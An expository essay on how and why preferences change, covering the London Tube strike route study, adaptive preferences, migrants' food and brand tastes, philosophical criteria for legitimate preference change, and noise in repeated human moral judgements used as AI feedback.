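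They then compared commuters who had to experiment because of the strike with those who did not, since even very regular commuters sometimes change their journey for other reasons. The cards record where people enter and leave the network but not where they change trains, which made it hard to tell who had been forced, so the researchers tried several definitions. The table covers 6,946 people who had made exactly the same journey every morning before the strike. It shows how much more likely the "forced" group was than the rest to make a different journey on 14 February, the last working day in the data.

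| Who counts as forced to experiment | Extra share making a different journey |
|---|---|
| Anyone who departed from their usual journey during the strike | 5.4 percentage points |
| Anyone whose usual first or last station closed | 2.6 points |
| Anyone whose journey time changed by a factor of at least 1.2, 1.5 or 2 | 1.2, 1.9 or 2.8 points |

Larcom and colleagues prefer the 5.4 estimate because the other definitions put many people who had to experiment into the comparison group. That is a fair point, but the first definition includes some people who changed their usual journey during the strike by choice, and they may be people who change routes readily anyway. Commuters had no say in whether their station closed, so 2.6 is the more cautious estimate, though probably too low. According to a University of Cambridge announcement, about one in 20 commuters whose stations closed or whose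 travel times changed considerably kept their new route. In the working paper, only the first row of the table is close to that figure.

The forced group also cut their travel time by about 20 seconds each way, on an average journey of 32 minutes. The 20-second average includes the many people who went back to their old route. If the gain came entirely from 5% of the group, those people saved an average of nearly seven minutes a trip. The cards don't record the walk at either end, so a longer walk may have offset some of the saving. The new route may also have been better in ways the cards don't record, such as being less crowded.

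Larcom and colleagues argue that the strike saved London's commuters more time than they lost to it. It added about 4.5 minutes to each journey in the forced group, or 18 minutes over two days of travelling there and back. At an average saving of 40 seconds a day, the group would recover this in 27 working days. But the data cover just six working days after the strike, so the researchers had to assume that the savings would continue.

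Larcom, Rauch and Willems's 2017 article in the Quarterly Journal of Economics reaches the same main conclusions as the working paper, though its estimates may differ. It seems to use a larger sample, since Ormerod mentions nearly 100,000 commuters in *Mind the gap*.

### Why it looks like learning

The Underground map shows the order of stations along each line but distorts the distances between them. Leicester Square and Covent Garden are only 260 metres apart, yet many people pay for the 20-second ride. Larcom and colleagues measured this distortion around each station. If commuters had been using poor routes because of the map, those in the most distorted areas should have learned the most from the strike. Commuters in those areas tended to be less likely to return to their old journey, although only six of the twelve estimates are significant at the usual 5% level. There was weaker evidence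 that people on slow lines were more likely to switch.

Some individual records also look like learning. One commuter always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf before the strike, and tried starting from Elverson Road during it. Afterwards this person alternated between the two routes before settling on the new one, as someone comparing them might. The strike also lasted two days, which is a short time to form a new habit.

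The strike was long enough for rationalization, though. In Kristin Laurin's field studies, people came to view new restrictions more favourably within days. Some commuters may have told themselves that they had never liked their old line, but that wouldn't explain why the group's journeys became faster, or why more people switched where the map was misleading.

### A forced trial, step by step

Suppose a woman knows that her usual line takes 32 minutes. She guesses from the map that a second route takes about 38 minutes. Her belief about its average time is a normal distribution with mean $m = 38$ and standard deviation $s = 4$. The true average is 28 minutes.

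The strike closes her line, so she takes the second route, and the trip takes 33 minutes. She reckons that the crowds and missing trains added 4 minutes, so she treats it as a normal trip of $y = 29$. A single trip is an imperfect guide to the average, and she allows for an error with standard deviation $\sigma = 2$. Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a belief in the light of evidence, gives her a new estimate of

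$$m' = m + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2}(y - m) = 38 + \frac{16}{20}(29 - 38) = 30.8.$$

When her line reopens, she compares 30.8 minutes on the second route with 32 on her old one, and stays with the second. She has preferred a shorter journey throughout, but her ranking of the two routes reverses because she now has a better idea of how long one of them takes.

Forced trials can also mislead. If she had forgotten to allow for the strike, she would have revised her estimate to 34 minutes and gone back to the slower route. Larcom and colleagues expect that more people would have switched if they had experimented on a normal day.

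She made the trip because her line was closed, but she changed her mind because of what she found out on the way. If she had tried the second route out of curiosity in January, she would have changed her mind in the same way. The fox learns nothing about the grapes and wants them less only because he can't reach them. So a constraint can cause a preference to change without making the new preference adaptive. We also have to ask whether the person would have changed her mind if she had found out the same things while the option was still open. The commuters who switched fairly clearly would have, because they kept their new route when they could have gone back. Elster's reversibility test also implies that their new preference isn't adaptive.

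Other cases are less clear. Larcom and colleagues mention that the British discovered port in the early eighteenth century, when a naval blockade cut off French wine. Drinkers may have found out that port was good. But the blockade lasted longer than the two-day strike, so they also had time to acquire a taste for port, or to persuade themselves that French wine had never been worth the money.

It took a strike to make people try another route, but the woman ought to try the second route even without one if she expects to keep the job for a year. On her original, mistaken estimate, there is only about a 7% chance that the second route is faster, and trying it will take her an extra 6 minutes on average. If one trip would show her which route is faster, the expected gain from knowing is about 7 seconds on each later trip. She would need 51 trips to make up the 6 minutes, or about ten weeks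 of morning commutes.

Larcom and colleagues make a similar calculation in money. They value a saving of 40 seconds a day for four years at about £380. If commuters were searching for routes optimally, someone would have to pay them more than that to try the best untested alternative for one day. The researchers find this implausible and conclude that people experiment too little. But their calculation assumes that commuters expected gains as large as those in the data, and a commuter who was too pessimistic about the alternatives would see less reason to try them. The 2017 article is more cautious than the working paper and says only that search costs alone are unlikely to explain the behaviour.

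### Mill's judges and the fully informed self

The commuter's new preference seems a better guide to her interests than the old one because she knows more. Many philosophers think that better-informed preferences are better guides in general. John Stuart Mill argued in the 1860s that the way to find out which of two pleasures is more valuable is to ask people who have experienced both. If nearly all of them prefer one, regardless of any feeling that they morally ought to, Mill held that it is the more valuable pleasure.

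Mill considered the objection that some people who have known the pleasures of the mind later give them up for cruder ones. He replied that they had lost the capacity for the higher pleasures through lack of time or opportunity, and had taken up the lower ones because they could get or enjoy nothing else. This is close to a description of adaptive preference, more than a century before Elster's. It also means that Mill's judges must have experienced both kinds of pleasure and still be able to enjoy both. The danger is that anyone who prefers the lower pleasure can then be dismissed as having lost the capacity for the higher one, so that the test always favors the higher pleasure.

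Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces modern **full-information accounts** of well-being to Mill. On these accounts, a person's good depends roughly on which options she would prefer for her own life if she knew fully and accurately what each would be like. Sobel's example is someone who has no desire to eat pineapple but would love it if he tried it. Eating it would be good for him even though he doesn't want to. Likewise, the second route was already better for the commuter in January, when she still preferred the first.

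David Enoch asks why someone who thinks that our desires *make* things good for us should care about informed desires rather than actual ones. We change a watch's batteries because there is a correct time for it to show, and doing so would be pointless if the correct time were whatever the watch showed. Sobel answers that information gives people an accurate idea of the options they are considering. In a careful ice-cream tasting, people cleanse their palates and try the flavours in different orders. This helps them find out what each flavour is like for them, even if there is no correct favourite. Sobel's answer works well for the commuter, who wanted a quick journey and was wrong about which route would provide it.

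Whole lives are harder to compare than ice creams. Connie Rosati raised two objections to full-information accounts in a 1995 article, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. A tactless woman, for example, might freely point out her friends' faults. To understand her situation fully, her ideal adviser (the fully informed version of herself) would have to feel the friends' discomfort, and might then want her to be kinder. But if she lacks that empathy, she may not care what her adviser wants. It is then unclear why the adviser's wishes should determine what is good for her.

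Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. A person can choose peach ice cream over licorice without becoming a different person, but a life of sympathy for others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" call for different sensibilities. She can fully appreciate either life only if she is already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both at once might have no stable character on which to base a preference.

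Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't shown that such an adviser is impossible, and suggests a more modest standard that requires the person to know only as much as she can. That makes the account easier to apply, but it may no longer exclude adaptive preferences. If the clerk from the earlier example has spent so long without prospects that she can no longer imagine herself as a nurse, she could meet the modest standard and still underrate nursing.

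If the adviser tried one life after the other, the first might affect how she judges the second. If she forgot the first life before starting the second, she couldn't compare them. Sobel raised objections of this kind in earlier work. In a discussion of *Against Utilitarianism*, a forum post about that work, one reader suggests accepting part of the result. If equally well-informed versions of a person disagree about which life is better, perhaps neither is better.

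Some experiences change a person in ways that should make us trust her judgment less. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* is an essay about whether full-information accounts could help specify what an AI system should do for a person. A commenter on the essay describes a man who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. This case is easy to resolve with information, because an AI system could replace his false belief with a true one, keep his values as they are, and work out that he wants water.

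In the commenter's next, harder example, a version of him who had become addicted to heroin would think heroin a wonderful idea, and would know more about taking it than he does now. He doesn't think this is a reason to give him heroin. He suggests judging possible experiences by his present values, rather than giving full weight to each future self's enthusiasm. This rules out heroin, but it could also prevent someone who finds opera tedious from learning to love it, unless she already values acquiring new tastes.

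### Are all changes of taste really changes in information?

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that economists explain behaviour as if tastes never changed and hardly differed between people. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. On this view, if someone starts behaving differently, economists should look for a change in prices, income, knowledge or skill. The London commuters fit this view well, since their apparent new taste for a different line is a new belief about it.

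Stigler and Becker's best-known example is music. People who listen to a lot of good music often come to want more of it. Stigler and Becker attribute this to "consumption capital", meaning that the listener has become better at getting enjoyment out of music, rather than to a change of taste. Suppose a novice needs three hours of listening to get as much enjoyment as an experienced listener gets in one. If an hour of her time is worth £10, the cost of that enjoyment falls from £30 to £10 as she gains experience, so she chooses more of it.

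Habits have a similar explanation. A shopper may keep going to the same shop because it isn't worth comparing prices every time. Let $C$ be the cost of a thorough search, $p$ the price of the item, and $\delta$ the rate at which the price she pays creeps up with each purchase after her last search. The number of purchases she should make between searches is about

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\delta p}}.$$

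If a search takes £5 worth of a shopper's time, the item costs £10 and its price rises by 1% with each purchase, she should search once every ten purchases. Her loyalty between searches doesn't show that she especially likes the shop. Larcom and colleagues' findings cast doubt on this kind of explanation for the commuters' habits, because avoiding a search would justify those habits only if trying an alternative for one day cost them more than £380.

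Even if Stigler and Becker are right, people's later preferences aren't necessarily better. On their view, advertising changes what people believe a product will do for them, and this "knowledge" may be real or fancied. An advert that makes someone overrate a car has changed her information without teaching her anything true. Changes in skill don't guarantee better preferences either. Stigler and Becker treat heroin as the reverse of music because past use reduces the euphoria from each later dose, so a user may take more while enjoying it less.

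Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and ask economists to judge it by how useful it is. That is reasonable for a research strategy, but it makes the thesis less helpful for deciding what happened to a particular person. An observer could describe almost any change of taste as a gain in some skill, and often the only sign of the skill is that the person now chooses differently. Other models, such as von Weizsäcker's, let preferences depend on what a person is used to, with no new information involved. The clerk who joined a choir and came to care more about her evenings than her career may have acquired a taste for singing or the skill to enjoy it more. Either way, there may be no false belief whose correction would make her want to be a nurse again. The commuter, by contrast, would return to her old line as soon as she learned that it had become faster.

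## Migrants' tastes: when a preference changes without new facts

People who move to a new region in the United States or India only partly adopt their neighbours' buying habits, and some continue for decades to prefer what was common where they grew up. If Stigler and Becker are right that tastes stay fixed, these migrants should soon buy what their neighbours buy, because they face the same prices and shops and can quickly learn what is on the shelves.

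In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012) combined records of Americans' purchases of packaged goods, such as coffee, with a survey of where the shoppers had lived. They looked at how people divided their spending between the two leading brands of each product. When people moved to another state, about 60% of the gap between the old and new states' spending patterns closed at once. Half of the remaining gap took more than 20 years to close, and a difference was still detectable 50 years after the move.

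Suppose brand A has 30% of the two brands' sales where a man grew up and 70% where he now lives. On average, migrants like him would buy A 54% of the time on arrival and take more than 20 years to reach 62%. The initial jump needs no change of taste, because A may be cheaper, easier to find or more heavily promoted in the new state. The later change is slow because of his past. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that brand preferences explain 40% of the geographic variation in market shares.

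He might still lack information, since he knows from experience what B is like and has to guess about A. But he can find out by buying a jar. Information does matter for some products. In a 2015 article with Jesse Shapiro, the same economists found that pharmacists chose national brands of headache remedy over store brands 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average shopper. The pills are physically equivalent, so much of that brand loyalty probably rests on a mistake. Two coffees, however, can taste different, and someone who knows both may like the one he grew up with better.

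### Going short of calories for familiar food

Food preferences could do much more harm in India, where many families were undernourished in the 1980s, than liking the wrong coffee does in America. Atkin (2016), in *The Caloric Costs of Culture*, quotes an official inquiry into the Bengal famine of 1943, which preceded the health survey in Singur. Large supplies of wheat and millet reached Bengal during the famine, but officials had little success persuading people to eat them instead of rice, and wheat deteriorated in storage.

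Atkin used two national surveys, from 1983 and 1987–88, that recorded how much of 169 foods about 240,000 households ate. He compared people who had moved between states with neighbours in the same village or city block. Migrants got 1.6% fewer calories than neighbours who spent the same amount on food and whose households were alike in size, age and occupation.

Migrants differed widely around this average. When both husband and wife had moved to a place where their home state's diet was an expensive way to get calories, the household got 7.2% fewer calories than its neighbours. Atkin estimates that with their neighbours' tastes, the median household in this group would have consumed 2,317 calories per person per day instead of 2,156, and the share of these households below the official calorie norms would have fallen from 57% to 46%. The loss was still about 5% among households that were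 already at least 500 calories short. But the quarter of migrants whose home diets best suited local prices got 2.1% more calories than their neighbours. This pattern makes it unlikely that migrants eat less just because they are a different sort of people.

Atkin also checked whether migrants simply didn't know about the local food:

- When he excluded everyone who had moved in the previous 20 years, the average loss disappeared. But migrants whose home diets were a poor fit for local prices still got 1.7% fewer calories.
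- The loss was no smaller in households with a literate head, who could presumably find things out more easily.
- Women usually buy and cook the food, so ignorance should matter most when only the wife has moved. Among households with unsuitable home diets, the loss was 1.9% when only the wife was a migrant and 3.3% when only the husband was. Atkin attributes the difference to husbands' greater bargaining power.
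- Migrants' diets resembled those of their home state only about half as strongly where the home diet was a costly source of calories. They seem to have known that it was expensive and cut back.

Together these results are good evidence of a taste rather than a gap in knowledge. They are weaker evidence about how fast tastes fade, because Atkin observed each household only once. The people who had moved 20 years earlier were different people from the recent arrivals, and those who missed their old food most may have gone home.

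The missing calories can measure how much a family values its familiar diet. This is a measure of decision utility, like the months of life that colostomy patients would give up. Atkin adds that the family must understand the consequences of its choice. If parents underestimate how much a poor diet will harm their children's health later, the missing calories overstate how much they value the food.

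### How scarcity becomes a taste

Atkin (2012), in *Trade, Tastes and Nutrition in India*, explains where such tastes come from. West Bengal lies in the Ganges delta and is ideal for rice, while Rajasthan is dry and better suited to wheat. In 1987–88, households in West Bengal spent 48% of their food budget on rice and 5% on wheat. Households in Rajasthan, where prices were similar, spent 1% on rice and 30% on wheat. If West Bengalis had divided their spending on the two grains as Rajasthanis did, they would have got 23% more calories.

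In Atkin's model, the first generation cares only about calories and variety, so it buys more of the cheaper grain. Its children grow up on that grain and like it more as adults, and then they feed it to their own children. Let $\theta_t$ be the share of its grain budget that generation $t$ spends on rice, and $c_t$ the share of grain calories that its children get from rice. A simple version of his assumption is

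$$\theta_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \nu\left(c_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $\nu$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of habit. Suppose $\nu$ is 0.8 and a calorie of rice costs a fifth less than a calorie of wheat. The first generation spends half its grain budget on rice and gets 56% of its grain calories from it. The next four generations spend 54%, 58%, 61% and 63% of their grain budgets on rice. If a new railway then makes wheat as cheap as rice, the adults of that last generation will still spend 63% on rice. Their children will spend 60% and their grandchildren 58%.

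A taste like this passes Elster's reversibility test because it persists after wheat becomes affordable. But the rice eaters haven't learned anything bad about wheat. Persistence therefore doesn't show that a preference came from learning, since childhood scarcity can leave a taste that lasts just as long.

It is less clear whether the taste for rice was ever adaptive. The migrants' parents bought rice because it was cheap, and the children came to like it. Nobody in the example wanted wheat and then gave up on it, as the fox did with the grapes. Their case is closer to that of Nussbaum's women in Andhra Pradesh, who had never formed certain wants. To tell the two kinds of case apart, an interviewer has to ask about the time before the option closed, and for a childhood taste there may have been no such time.

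Atkin notes that his model would look the same if people's tastes never changed but families handed down recipes that made the local grain taste good. Stigler and Becker would prefer that interpretation. But a bride who joins a local household can learn to cook wheat from her husband's relatives, and Atkin found that households consumed fewer calories even when only the wife had moved. Missing recipes are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

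### Properties that start to matter

Suppose a woman from West Bengal marries into a family in Rajasthan. For years she buys rice whenever she can. Twenty years later she prefers wheat bread, although she has known all along how it tastes, what it costs and who eats it. Franz Dietrich and Christian List have developed a model of this kind of change in several papers since 2011.

In their model, every option has many properties, but only some of them matter to a person at a given time. Let $M$ be the set of properties that matter to her, and let $x_M$ be the properties in $M$ that option $x$ has. She also has a fixed ranking, $\geq$, of bundles of properties. Then

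$$x \succsim_M y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad x_M \geq y_M .$$

At first, the woman cares whether food reminds her of home and whether it is cheap. Rice reminds her of home and wheat is cheap, and she prefers rice because she ranks the reminder of home above cheapness. Later she also cares about sharing meals with her neighbours, which she can do with wheat but not rice. She ranks cheapness and shared meals together above the reminder of home, so she now prefers wheat. Her preference has reversed, but her beliefs and her underlying ranking are the same.

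Dietrich and List derive this representation from two main conditions. If two options have the same properties among those that matter to a person, she is indifferent between them. If a new property starts to matter but neither option has it, her preference between them stays the same. For example, developing a passion for fish shouldn't by itself change how she ranks plain rice and plain bread. The second condition gives the model some testable content, because an interviewer could find cases that violate it.

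If the woman had revised a belief, as the commuter did, new evidence could lead her back to rice, for example if she found that bread upsets her stomach. On Dietrich and List's account, there is no belief to correct. She would go back to rice if she stopped caring about her neighbours, or if memories of home came to matter more than the fixed ranking allows. The model can represent the second change only by adding further properties.

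The model also covers sour grapes. The fox may stop caring about sweetness, or start caring whether food is within reach. If the newly important property is "available to me", the new preference looks adaptive. But people can't always say which properties shape their preferences, and an observer who is free to choose the properties can make the model fit almost any change.

### Can every change be redescribed as a change of belief?

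In a 2009 article, Richard Bradley examined the claim that economists can explain all behaviour with fixed tastes. He compared three models of preference change. In the first, a person's preferences change only when they become certain of new information. In the second, their degrees of belief can also shift in other ways, and in the third, their tastes can change too. Bradley argues that the first two models, which keep tastes fixed, don't cover every case.

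His framework comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The desirability of an option is an average over the ways it might turn out, weighted by how likely the person thinks they are:

$$V(A) = \sum_s P(s \mid A)\, V(A \text{ and } s).$$

Suppose the woman values a rice dinner at 6, a dinner with good bread at 8 and one with bad bread at 2. She thinks the local bread is equally likely to be good or bad, so a bread dinner is worth 5 to her and she chooses rice. If she learns of a baker whose bread is good nine times out of ten, the value of a bread dinner rises to 7.4 and she switches to bread. If her taste changes instead, she may still expect good bread half the time but now value a dinner with good bread at 10 and one with bad bread at 4. A bread dinner is then worth 7 on average, so she also switches to bread.

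Asking a migrant how much she values a fully described meal might show whether her taste has changed or she has only learned something, which her choice of dinner doesn't show. If she has only learned where to buy good bread, she values a good loaf as much as she always did, but if her taste has changed, she values that same loaf more.

A defender of fixed tastes could reply that no description of the outcomes is ever complete. If we divide them into bread she enjoys and bread she doesn't, her change of taste becomes a change in how likely she thinks she is to enjoy bread. This redescription is coherent, but it doesn't show that her earlier preference was wrong. She was right in her first year to believe that she wouldn't enjoy bread, and she is right twenty years later to believe that she will. The commuter corrected a false estimate of how long a journey took, whereas the woman has held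 true beliefs about two different times. Calling the change "learning" therefore gives her later preference no special authority.

### Choosing who to become

Moving to another state may change a person's friends, ambitions and idea of a good life, as well as her taste in bread. L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), distinguishes two effects of such experiences. An experience is epistemically transformative if a person learns something from it that she couldn't have known otherwise, such as what a new fruit tastes like. It is personally transformative if it changes what she cares about. Having a child or emigrating may do both.

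Paul thinks this is a problem for the ordinary advice to choose the life one expects to prefer. Before the move, the woman can't fully imagine living in Rajasthan, and she may come to judge it by standards she doesn't yet have. Asking earlier migrants whether they are glad they went would help her predict her own answer, but if migrants adapt to wherever they go, most will say yes. Their satisfaction doesn't settle whether she should judge the move by her present standards or by the ones she would acquire. Paul suggests that people sometimes have to decide whether they want to discover who they would become.

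Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), discusses people who try to acquire a value that they don't yet fully grasp. A student in a music appreciation class may find symphonies dull but suspect that she is missing something. She can't give the reasons that a music lover could, and she regards her present reasons as inadequate. Elster's character planner, by contrast, already understands her goal, which is to be less frustrated. The migrant is planning her character if she learns to like bread in order to stop missing rice, but she is aspiring if she thinks there is something in the local cooking that she can't yet taste.

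It makes sense to give an aspirant's later preference more authority, because she was trying to acquire it and judged her earlier preference by it. But a person can aspire to a value that isn't worth having. A young bride, for example, could sincerely aspire to be the kind of wife who never wants anything for herself.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew offers a way to weigh the earlier and later standards. He treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, each with its own utilities, and proposes that she choose by a weighted average of those utilities. Suppose the woman is thinking of moving back to West Bengal after ten years. The numbers below are invented, and the last row covers the older self she would become under each choice.

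| Self | Value of going back | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|
| As a girl in West Bengal | 9 | 3 |
| Now | 7 | 5 |
| In old age | 7 | 9 |

If her present and future selves get half the weight each, both options score 7. Shifting any weight equally from both of them to the girl makes going back the better option, while shifting weight from her present self to her future self makes staying better. Pettigrew allows people considerable freedom in choosing the weights, though he argues that past selves can deserve some. His method makes the disagreement precise, but it requires utilities that are comparable across selves. After scale recalibration, the 9 in old age may represent less utility than the girl's 9.

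The average also counts her older self's contentment in full, whether she came to love Rajasthan or gave up on everything else. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, accepts a similar conclusion and argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in her life and unobjectionable from another. That seems right about the migrant, but someone who wants to help her still has to choose which point in her life to judge from.

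### When does the later preference have authority?

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several criteria for a legitimate preference change. The table applies them to the woman's childhood taste for rice and her later taste for wheat.

| Criterion | Taste for rice | Taste for wheat |
|---|---|---|
| No one manipulated her | Passes, since her parents bought what was cheap | Passes, unless her in-laws set out to change her |
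| She endorsed the change beforehand | Doesn't apply to an infant | Fails if she dreaded losing her old tastes |
| She endorses it afterwards | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| It fits her wishes about how her preferences should change | Doesn't apply to an infant | Passes if she hoped to fit in |
| She could have resisted or corrected it | Fails, as it would for any child | Depends on who decided what the family ate |

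The ban on manipulation depends heavily on what someone intended. The famine inquiry suggested serving cereals other than rice in school meals, because children's tastes are more flexible than adults' and the new tastes might last into adult life. Such a programme would deliberately change what children like, while poverty changes it without anyone intending it. It would be odd to treat only the school meals as suspect. American brand preferences are harder to judge, because companies advertise to create them. An advert that informs people about a product isn't manipulation, but repetition may make a brand seem better without giving people any new information.

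Requiring people to endorse a change beforehand is too strict as a general rule, because it would exclude many tastes that they acquire by accident and are glad to have. Endorsement afterwards is too easy to get, as with Elster's labourer, who approved of wherever he lived. Bruckner's test also requires reflection, and Colburn's requires that the preference could survive the person knowing its explanation. The migrant's taste for rice passes both. She can say "I like rice because it was cheap where I grew up" and enjoy her dinner just as much.

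Matija Franklin and colleagues, writing in 2022 about AI systems that change what people want, emphasize a person's preferences about preference change. This approach distinguishes between migrants who care about different things. One woman wants her tastes to change so that she can feel at home, while another sees her cooking as part of being Bengali and would regard the same change as a loss. But most people have never considered how they want their taste in grain to develop. Such wishes can also adapt. Someone with no prospect of going home may come to wish that she didn't miss it.

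Nora Ammann, in a series of essays published in 2023, ties the legitimacy of a preference change to self-determination, meaning whether the person keeps the ability to steer the change, including the ability to notice it and correct its course. Atkin's findings suggest why this could matter to migrants. A household's diet seems to have reflected the migrant's tastes more when only the husband had moved than when only the wife had. A man who comes to like wheat while he could still insist on rice has had more control over the change than a woman who comes to like it by eating what her mother-in-law cooks. The first four criteria could easily give the same result for both of them.

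That makes Ammann's criterion the most informative of the five for an adult's change of taste, though it requires evidence about preferences and about money and power within the household. It can't be a requirement for all preferences, because nobody directs how her first tastes form. If those tastes had no authority, she would have no basis for directing how later ones form.

### Dorsey's objection

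All these criteria concern how a preference changed. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dale Dorsey argues that adaptation doesn't explain what is wrong with the preferences that worry philosophers.

Two pairs of cases support the objection. In the first, two women think it is acceptable for their husbands to hit them. One came to think so after finding that she had no way to leave. The other could have left at any time and took the view from a preacher she admired. If the first woman's acceptance is a poor guide to what is good for her, so is the second's, although a lack of options doesn't explain it. In the second pair, two people love rice, one because wheat was too expensive when she was a child and the other because he tried every grain in a well-stocked shop. Scarcity shaped her taste but not his, but that seems a poor reason to respect his more. Adaptation is therefore neither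 necessary nor sufficient to make a preference defective.

In *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020), Seena Eftekhari replies to Dorsey that adaptive preferences are defective because they involve an error of reasoning. This fits the fox, who moves from "I can't have the grapes" to "they aren't worth having". It also explains why the taste for rice seems harmless, since liking a food isn't inferred from anything. But Dorsey could agree and answer that the problem is then the bad reasoning, which would be just as bad if no option had become unavailable.

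Rosa Terlazzo gives a different reply in an earlier paper, *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (2016), which places requirements on the options a person has rather than on the option she ends up preferring. On this approach, the clerk's preference for office work can be a sign of injustice even if there is nothing wrong with office work or with her. The approach directs attention to the certificate rule that kept her out of nursing. This shows why the history matters politically, but not how far to rely on the clerk when she says she would rather stay.

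The best reply to Dorsey is that adaptation affects what a preference is evidence of. Suppose that when both careers are open, 90% of the people who would be better off as nurses prefer nursing, and so do 10% of the people who would be better off as clerks. A preference for clerking is then nine times as common among those whom clerking suits. Now close nursing, and let four in five of the people who wanted it switch to clerking, whichever career would suit them:

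| | Better off as nurses | Better off as clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer clerking, both careers open | 10% | 90% |
| Prefer clerking, nursing closed | 82% | 98% |
| Prefer nursing, nursing closed | 18% | 2% |

When nursing is closed, a preference for clerking is only 1.2 times as common among people whom clerking suits as among others, so it is very weak evidence that clerking suits someone. A remaining wish to be a nurse is still nine times as common among people whom nursing suits, which supports Elster's idea that wants for things out of reach deserve some trust. This holds even if closing an option makes no single preference defective. So even if Dorsey is right about what makes a preference bad, an adviser has reason to ask whether the clerk's options had closed.

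The argument assumes that nursing can be better for someone who no longer prefers it. That is plausible for careers, since a job affects her income, health and independence as well as her enjoyment, but it is only partly true for food. The migrant needs calories whatever her tastes, but her liking for rice is much of what makes a rice dinner good for her, even though scarcity produced the liking. Atkin takes both calories and tastes into account in his advice on food aid. He points out that much food aid arrives as yellow maize, although much of Africa strongly prefers white, and suggests vouchers that would let hungry people choose the foods they like.

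## Repeated judgements about kidney patients: changed minds and noise in human feedback

The migrants' tastes changed over decades, and moving to a new region helps explain why. People who give feedback on AI systems sometimes reverse an answer within days, without any obvious change in their lives. A reversal could reflect learning or new values, or it could be **noise**, which is variation in a person's answers without any change in what they know or want. Raters produce noise when they are tired or distracted, or when two options seem equally good and they pick one arbitrarily.

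In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied reversals in people's judgements about a moral decision that AI systems might one day help with. They showed members of the public pairs of invented patients and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. Each profile listed eight features, such as the years of life the patient would gain, the number of children who depended on them and their past violent crimes.

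Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, about two days apart. Six scenarios came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks in them. These people were probably more careful than those who dropped out, so the results may understate how often raters change their answers.

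Some of the repeated scenarios were fairly easy. In one, the first patient would gain 15 years of life, compared with 10 for the second, but looked worse on the other seven features. In a harder one, the patients differed in only four ways. Patient A was obese and had no children, but didn't drink and had no criminal record. Patient B was of normal weight and had three children, but had drunk a little every day and committed two violent crimes.

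### Response stability and model stability

The first measure, **response stability**, describes how consistently a person answers one repeated scenario:

$$RS = \frac{\text{times she gave her more common answer}}{\text{times she saw the scenario}}.$$

If someone sees a scenario ten times and chooses A eight times, their score is 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.5, but a person who tossed a coin every time would average about 0.62 over ten answers, because one side usually comes out ahead by luck.

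The formula does not depend on the order of the answers. A person who chooses A five times and then B five times scores 0.5, as does a person who alternates between them, although only the first appears to have changed her mind.

**Model stability** uses all the answers in a session. For each session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that gives every feature a weight and predicts the person's choices. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random comparisons, and calculated

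$$MS = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85% of comparisons and chance would give 50%, model stability is 0.7.

A low score doesn't prove that the person now decides differently, because 60 answers are a small sample for estimating eight weights. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had examined this problem in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, a smaller kidney study with ten sessions. They simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule, such as comparing waiting times first and using other features only to break ties. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed only about 88% of the time. Agreement was about 80% for real participants, and about 74% between models of two different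 people.

So more than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions could have arisen without any change in how that person decides. Boerstler and colleagues attribute the rest to people changing how they decide. But their simulated participants never made random slips, which would also make the models differ more.

### Close calls and simpler rules

Participants in the larger study departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the scenario. They did so more often in scenarios that were hard for them, meaning that the weights inferred from their other answers gave the two patients similar scores. People who used more features also gave less stable answers.

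Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability isn't just random noise, because it depends on how people deliberate. The link between instability and difficulty doesn't establish this, because random variation around a constant view would also produce more reversals on close calls. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater with fixed weights picks her preferred patient 95% of the time when the gap between the two patients' scores is 3, but only 62% of the time when it is 0.5.

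However, careless clicking doesn't seem to be the main cause. In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to confirm each choice, and participants changed their answer in fewer than 2% of the repeated scenarios. In the controversial scenarios, participants took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones. Some may have been indifferent between the patients, a consistent attitude that a forced choice can't record.

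The session models give better evidence of real change. Two models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, whereas constant noise would lower agreement equally at any distance. The correlation was weak (−0.12), which may be because some people changed much more than others. Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on each measure:

| Answers to repeated scenarios | Session models | People | What happened over time |
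|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with few features and came to rely on fewer |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features and came to rely on fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features, with shifting weights |

The people who simplified their decisions thus gave the steadiest repeated answers. Keswani and colleagues report that the last group's cumulative "model shift" rose strongly across sessions, but this evidence is harder to interpret. The measure is a running total of squared changes in the weights, so it can only go up, and random errors in the estimated weights would also raise it.

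Instability also made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate model for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. When they trained a single language model on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points, although that model did worse than the individual models for every group.

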